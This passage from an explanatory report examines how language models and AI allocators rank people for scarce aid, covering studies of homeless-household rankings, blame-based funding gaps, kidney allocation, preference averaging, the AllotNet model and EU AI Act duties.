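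Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting the same people's later choices from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. The models also learned to flip coins, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

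### Ranking homeless households

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, gave eight models the ten pairs of homeless households that Kube and colleagues had shown to people. When the models were given only the predicted risks, seven favoured the household with the better predicted outcome, while GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always favoured the more vulnerable one. People had been divided between these rules, so an official who chose a model for its price could also be unknowingly choosing a rule.

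The researchers then had two small models rank real households from their answers to official questionnaires in St. Louis. They ran each model twice and compared the lists by rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement):

| Agreement between | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of Llama | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Two runs of DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| The models and the main official vulnerability score | −0.19 to 0.12 | −0.20 to 0.22 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

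A household's place depended heavily on which run an official happened to use. In effect, this is a lottery that nobody has announced.

The models didn't match caseworkers well either. When comparing two single adults, only one of whom had received intensive housing help, the official score ranked the recipient higher 69% of the time, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek about 52%. For families and young people, every method was close to guessing. Caseworkers' decisions are an imperfect standard because they also depended on what housing was available. Critics have also found biases in the official score.

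The researchers used small models so that confidential records would stay on their own computers. The results are a poor guide to today's strongest models, but an agency with sensitive data and little money might choose a small model for the same reason.

### Whether models penalise people for their own misfortune

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested how 14 models respond to requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. In one task, each model divided $10,000 among several requests. People whose problems had an outside cause, such as being laid off, got $469 more on average than people whose problems came from their own choice, such as leaving a job to look for a better one. People in the second group got $691 more than those whose problems had a stigmatised cause, such as being fired over drinking. In this last group, people who were trying to change got $795 more than those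 who weren't.

This follows a pattern found in surveys about who deserves welfare, although Lukk didn't ask people to judge the same requests. Lukk warns against treating agreement with these judgements as an ideal. Some of the gap might also reflect expected benefit, since a month's rent may do less for someone who is likely to lose their next job because of drinking. This explanation is weaker for the gap between people who were laid off and people who quit.

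Race and gender made much less difference. When requests were identical except for names that suggested different races, most models split the money equally every time. When the stories varied too, as they would in practice, they rarely did, and the average gap between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. These averages measure only the size of the gap, not which group received more, so chance could explain part of the increase. But an agency that tested a model only on nearly identical requests could easily miss a bias.

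Models behaved very differently when asked directly about blame. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. Models and people gave almost identical ratings of how responsible such patients were for their behaviour, at 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Their allocations were far apart:

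| | People | Models using extended reasoning | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

Most models chose at random instead, and they rated deciding by behaviour as much less fair than people did. Some reasoning models held the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. Most of these acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside, citing fairness or equal treatment.

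The earlier kidney study found that models rarely flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the scenario. In theirs, the patients were otherwise identical and the habit had no effect on how well the transplant would work, so blame was the only thing left to decide on. In the funding requests, models could act on blame by giving someone a little less rather than nothing, and nobody asked them whether that was fair. An agency therefore can't learn how a model will treat blame by asking it about fairness.

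Whether a model should penalise people for bad habits is a separate question. Most respondents in the British liver survey wanted drinking to count against patients, so a model that ignores it departs from public opinion. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus that this kind of penalty is justified, and someone who became addicted as a teenager could reasonably reject it. A doctor might also wrongly assume that a model which describes the patient as responsible will take that into account.

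### Weights and floors

In the town-and-district example, the district comes first once a death averted there counts more than twice as much as one in the town. As with the food-stamp advertisements, a fixed weight (w) makes the result change abruptly:

| Share of budget for the district | Expected deaths averted in town | In district | Total | Weighted total if w = 1.9 | Weighted total if w = 2.1 |
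|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 14 | 3 | 17 | 19.7 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 0 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 21 |

The best choice is to give the district nothing at 1.9 and everything at 2.1, so a small disagreement about values would move the whole budget.

A floor avoids this by guaranteeing the district a minimum share. Reserving 30% of the budget pays for 60 of the district's 200 children and averts 3 deaths there, but 6 more children die in the town. The total falls from 20 deaths averted to 17. The agency can publish that difference and let people decide whether to accept it.

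Floors can also waste money. If the convoy's chance of arriving fell from 50% to 10%, the reserved $30,000 would avert 0.6 deaths, compared with 6 if the agency spent it in the town. A sensible floor would not apply when aid has little chance of getting through. Alternatively, the agency could hold the money until the road opens.

### Limits on discrimination

An allocator also needs limits that no gain in total benefit can override. It must ignore characteristics such as race and religion. It must not count saving a disabled person's life as worth less, a limit that follows from the disability objection to Oregon's list. But ignoring a characteristic doesn't guarantee equal results, and there is more than one kind of equality.

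In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) showed 13 people who influence housing policy in Los Angeles two versions of a limit on an AI system. The system would assign housing to maximise the expected number of people who leave homelessness, which is close to allocating aid by expected value. One version of the limit gave each racial group housing at the same rate. The other made each group equally likely to leave homelessness for good.

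Suppose two groups of 100 people share 70 homes, and nobody leaves homelessness without one. In the first group 80% of those housed stay housed, and in the second 60% do:

| Rule | Homes for each group | People who stay housed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 70 and 0 | 56 and 0 |
| Equal rates of housing | 35 and 35 | 28 and 21 |
| Equal rates of success | 30 and 40 | 24 and 24 |

The choice matters in Los Angeles, where Black people receive long-term supportive housing at least as often as other groups but return to homelessness much more often. In the example, either limit results in seven or eight fewer successes than the maximising rule, which gives the second group no homes.

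The policymakers welcomed the idea of an AI tool if it was carefully designed and worked alongside human decision-makers, although they didn't agree on the design. The group included people who had been homeless, but its members had been chosen for their influence, so their views may differ from those of people waiting for a home.

### Abstaining, giving reasons and hearing appeals

An allocator should refer a case to a person when its evidence doesn't settle the ranking. With a weight of 2.5 on deaths averted in the district, the district comes first only if the convoy has more than a 40% chance of arriving. If staff can say only that the chance is between 30% and 70%, either place could come first. The system should report that instead of ranking the places as if the midpoint were known. It should do the same when it knows the facts but the ranking depends on whose values it uses.

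If the system abstained too often, staff would have to do the work it was supposed to save them, and aid would arrive late. The agency could set a default for unresolved cases, such as dividing the money or holding a public lottery.

A useful reason includes the fact that would have changed the decision. If the weight were 1.5, the agency could say that it funded the town because it estimated the convoy's chance of success at 50%, and that it would have funded the district instead if the estimate had been above 67%. A driver who knows the road could then dispute the estimate, but would have nothing to dispute if the agency only listed the factors that the model considered.

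When applicants supply the data, openness can help them manipulate the result. Johnston and colleagues report that officials in Los Angeles hide parts of the matching process partly to stop people from "gaming" it. An agency could publish the weights and the reasons for them but check important answers independently.

An appeal has to reach a person who can change the result while the aid is still useful. In Kakuma, even families who won their appeals went without food for at least a month. Reserving 5% of the budget for successful appeals would reduce the expected number of deaths averted by about one in 20 if the agency never used the money. The reduction would be smaller if appeals found people whom the ranking should have put first.

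### Why an average can produce a rule few people hold

Setting the weights by averaging many people's answers seems fair, but it can produce an allocation that most of them oppose. Suppose 60 people out of 100 think a death averted in the district should count the same as one in the town, and the other 40 think it should count four times as much. The average weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. That is above 2, so the whole budget goes to the district, even though nobody chose a weight of 2.2 and 60% of people wanted the money to go to the town.

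A system that learns from people's choices can go wrong in a similar way. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers at a time and teaching the model to score the preferred answers higher. Nowak cites a proof that this method ranks options as a Borda count does when people's preferences depend on information the model doesn't have. The Borda count is the kind of points voting that WeBuildAI used for food donations.

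Suppose the agency can also hold the money until next month:

| | 60 people | 40 people | Points (2 for 1st, 1 for 2nd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the town | 1st | 3rd | 120 |
| Fund the district | 2nd | 1st | 140 |
| Hold the money | 3rd | 2nd | 40 |

The district wins, even though 60% of people prefer the town to it. If the agency removed the option of holding the money, which nobody ranked first, the town would win by 60 points to 40. So the result depends on which other options the training questions happened to include.

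Taking the middle answer instead of the average would give a weight of 1, the majority's choice, but the 40 people who care most about the district would get nothing. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting method avoids every problem of this kind. The people setting the weights therefore have to choose a method too, and they could choose one that lets a large minority secure a floor.

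### What AllotNet does about averaging

AllotNet, the model that Nowak proposed in November 2026, represents different views separately by learning eight sets of weights on its seven criteria. A second part of the model uses details such as a person's language and country to estimate which mixture of the eight best predicts that person's choices. Someone could then see that two groups disagree and what they disagree about, whereas an ordinary model would blend their views into one score.

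Someone still has to decide which group's weights should apply to a particular household. Nowak leaves this decision, the hardest one, to a person who sets the weights, can see what they are choosing between, and can overrule the results.

The part of AllotNet that spends the budget also comes closer to expected value than Nowak's warning about "cold cost-effectiveness" might suggest. It scores each possible package of aid for a household:

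value = (0.5 + 0.5 × r) × (sum of each criterion's weight × the predicted fall in need on it)

Here r is the predicted share of the gain that will last. The planner favours the packages with the most value per dollar. Suppose a $600 package would lower one household's need score by 0.6, and a $200 package would lower another's by 0.4. If the same share of each gain is predicted to last, the planner helps the second household first because it gains twice as much per dollar, even if the first is in greater need. Nowak acknowledges that this order can differ from a ranking by need.

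AllotNet can't reject anyone, but if there is money for 800 households and 1,000 are in the review queue, the last 200 get nothing unless a reviewer moves them up. Reviewers who start at the top might never see those households, so a real safeguard would also have reviewers check some cases from the bottom.

Nowak tested AllotNet on 98 million simulated choices generated from known preferences, and it passed all 16 planned checks. This shows that the method can recover preferences like those in the simulation, but not that real people have such preferences. The only real data so far are 206 answers from 12 people, which Nowak set aside as internal testing. The planned study will be far smaller than the simulation, so Nowak intends to compare AllotNet with an established statistical method that works better with small samples.

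Nowak won't name the seven criteria until August 2030, because participants who knew them might answer differently. That is reasonable for an experiment, but an agency that used the model before then would fail Daniels and Sabin's first condition, since it couldn't tell people which criteria it had used to rank them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some of these safeguards for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, such as health care, and AI that sets priorities for emergency services or emergency patients.

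The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that are close to the cases here. A system is high-risk if it ranks applicants for social housing, allocates limited hours of home care, or prioritises claims for income support when resources are short. A system can be high-risk even if it only makes recommendations to an official. A tool that only identifies people who may need preventive care isn't high-risk, as long as nobody uses its results to prioritise or exclude them.

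Nowak notes that a charity's own system clearly falls into the public-benefits category only when the charity acts on behalf of a public authority. A charity that ranks families for its own cash grants might therefore have fewer duties than a welfare office using the same software.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires public bodies to assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

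These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the dates moved because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The regulation also lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. A welfare office could then check whether its ranking disadvantaged an ethnic group, which is hard without knowing who belongs to that group.

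The Act regulates how authorities build and supervise an allocator but doesn't specify whether they should rank by need or by benefit, or how much weight they should give the worst off. A system that sent the whole budget to the town and one that reserved 30% for the district could both comply.
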